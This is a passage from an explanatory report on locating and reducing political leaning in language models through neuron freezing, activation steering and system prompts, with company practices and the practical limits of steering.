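When the researchers copied the general neurons' activity from a right-leaning model into the original model, its answers moved right on every topic. Copying the topic-specific neurons' activity mainly moved answers on that topic. This is better evidence that the neurons affect the model's political answers than an accurate probe would be. A nonpolitical comparison would strengthen the evidence, because some of these neurons may respond to any change of style.

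Developers can use this finding by freezing the general neurons during fine-tuning. In Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the average drift on other topics from 0.63 to 0.42, on a scale where stances run from −1 to 1. Freezing random neurons did not help. The paper describes the improvement as about 20%, which appears to be the absolute drop of 0.21, but the drop is about a third of the original drift. Freezing limits new leaning but does not remove an existing lean, which would require another method.

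### What companies say they do

Anthropic describes using both a system prompt and character training to make Claude even-handed. It describes the system prompt as helpful but not foolproof. Character training uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit a list of traits. Since early 2024, the list has included traits related to politics, such as avoiding rhetoric that could unduly influence people. Before the 2026 midterms, Anthropic again described this combination, saying that training builds in balance and the prompt reinforces it in every Claude.ai conversation. Developers who use the API do not get that prompt automatically, which is one reason an app and the model behind it can behave differently.

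The company has had political reasons to explain itself. Fortune (2025) reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, had publicly accused it of pushing liberal ideology. OpenAI publishes neutrality goals in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave.

Steering is missing from these accounts, even though Anthropic tested political features on Claude in 2024. No laboratory appears to have announced that it steers a released product toward political balance. A laboratory could do so without announcing it, but Anthropic concluded that feature steering might not yet be reliable, which is a plausible reason for not using it.

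### What steering still offers

Making a control vector takes less data and computation than retraining. Zou's method needs at most 128 pairs of texts and no training, while PoliTune used thousands of pairs. The computation saved is modest for a small model, since PoliTune needed only one graphics processor, but it grows with the size of the model. Applying the vector means adding 4,096 numbers at one layer, which is trivial next to the billions of multiplications a model performs for each token, whereas a long system prompt takes up space in every conversation.

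A developer can also adjust a vector's strength or switch it off for a request such as a campaign speech. Prompts offer less precise control, since Anthropic found that a stronger instruction can have less effect than a milder one. Adjusting steering strength is also imprecise, as Kim's essays showed. Retraining with LoRA allows similar adjustments, because developers can scale or detach the small weight matrices it adds.

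Steering may be most useful as a test of where a model's political leaning is located, because it can show whether the model uses a direction that a probe has found. The late attention heads in Kim's experiment failed that test. Tam's ablations in *The Amplifying Mirror* left some of the leaning in place, so the paper's conclusion that researchers can locate partisan bias precisely is too strong. Even a rough location can help with other methods, for example by suggesting which parts of a model to freeze during training.

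### What steering needs

The main obstacle to steering is access to the model. Any user can write a prompt, and some companies let customers fine-tune their closed models. Adding a control vector requires software that can read and change activations while the model runs, which in practice means having the weights or relying on the company that has them. A government agency that buys access to a closed model could add its own instructions about neutrality, but it would have to ask the seller to steer the model.

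Steering also requires new work for each model. With the method Nadeem and colleagues used, someone has to record new activations and train a new classifier for each layer. A vector from one model won't fit another if their activations have different lengths, and even if the lengths match, the same position can mean something else. A prompt can be pasted into a new model, although its effect needs checking too.

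One vector per model may also not be enough. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports gains of 0.14 to 0.19 points on AxBench from tuning settings for each concept instead of sharing them. If political issues differ as much as those concepts do, a developer would need separate settings for taxes, abortion and immigration, and would have to retest them all whenever further training changed the model's weights.
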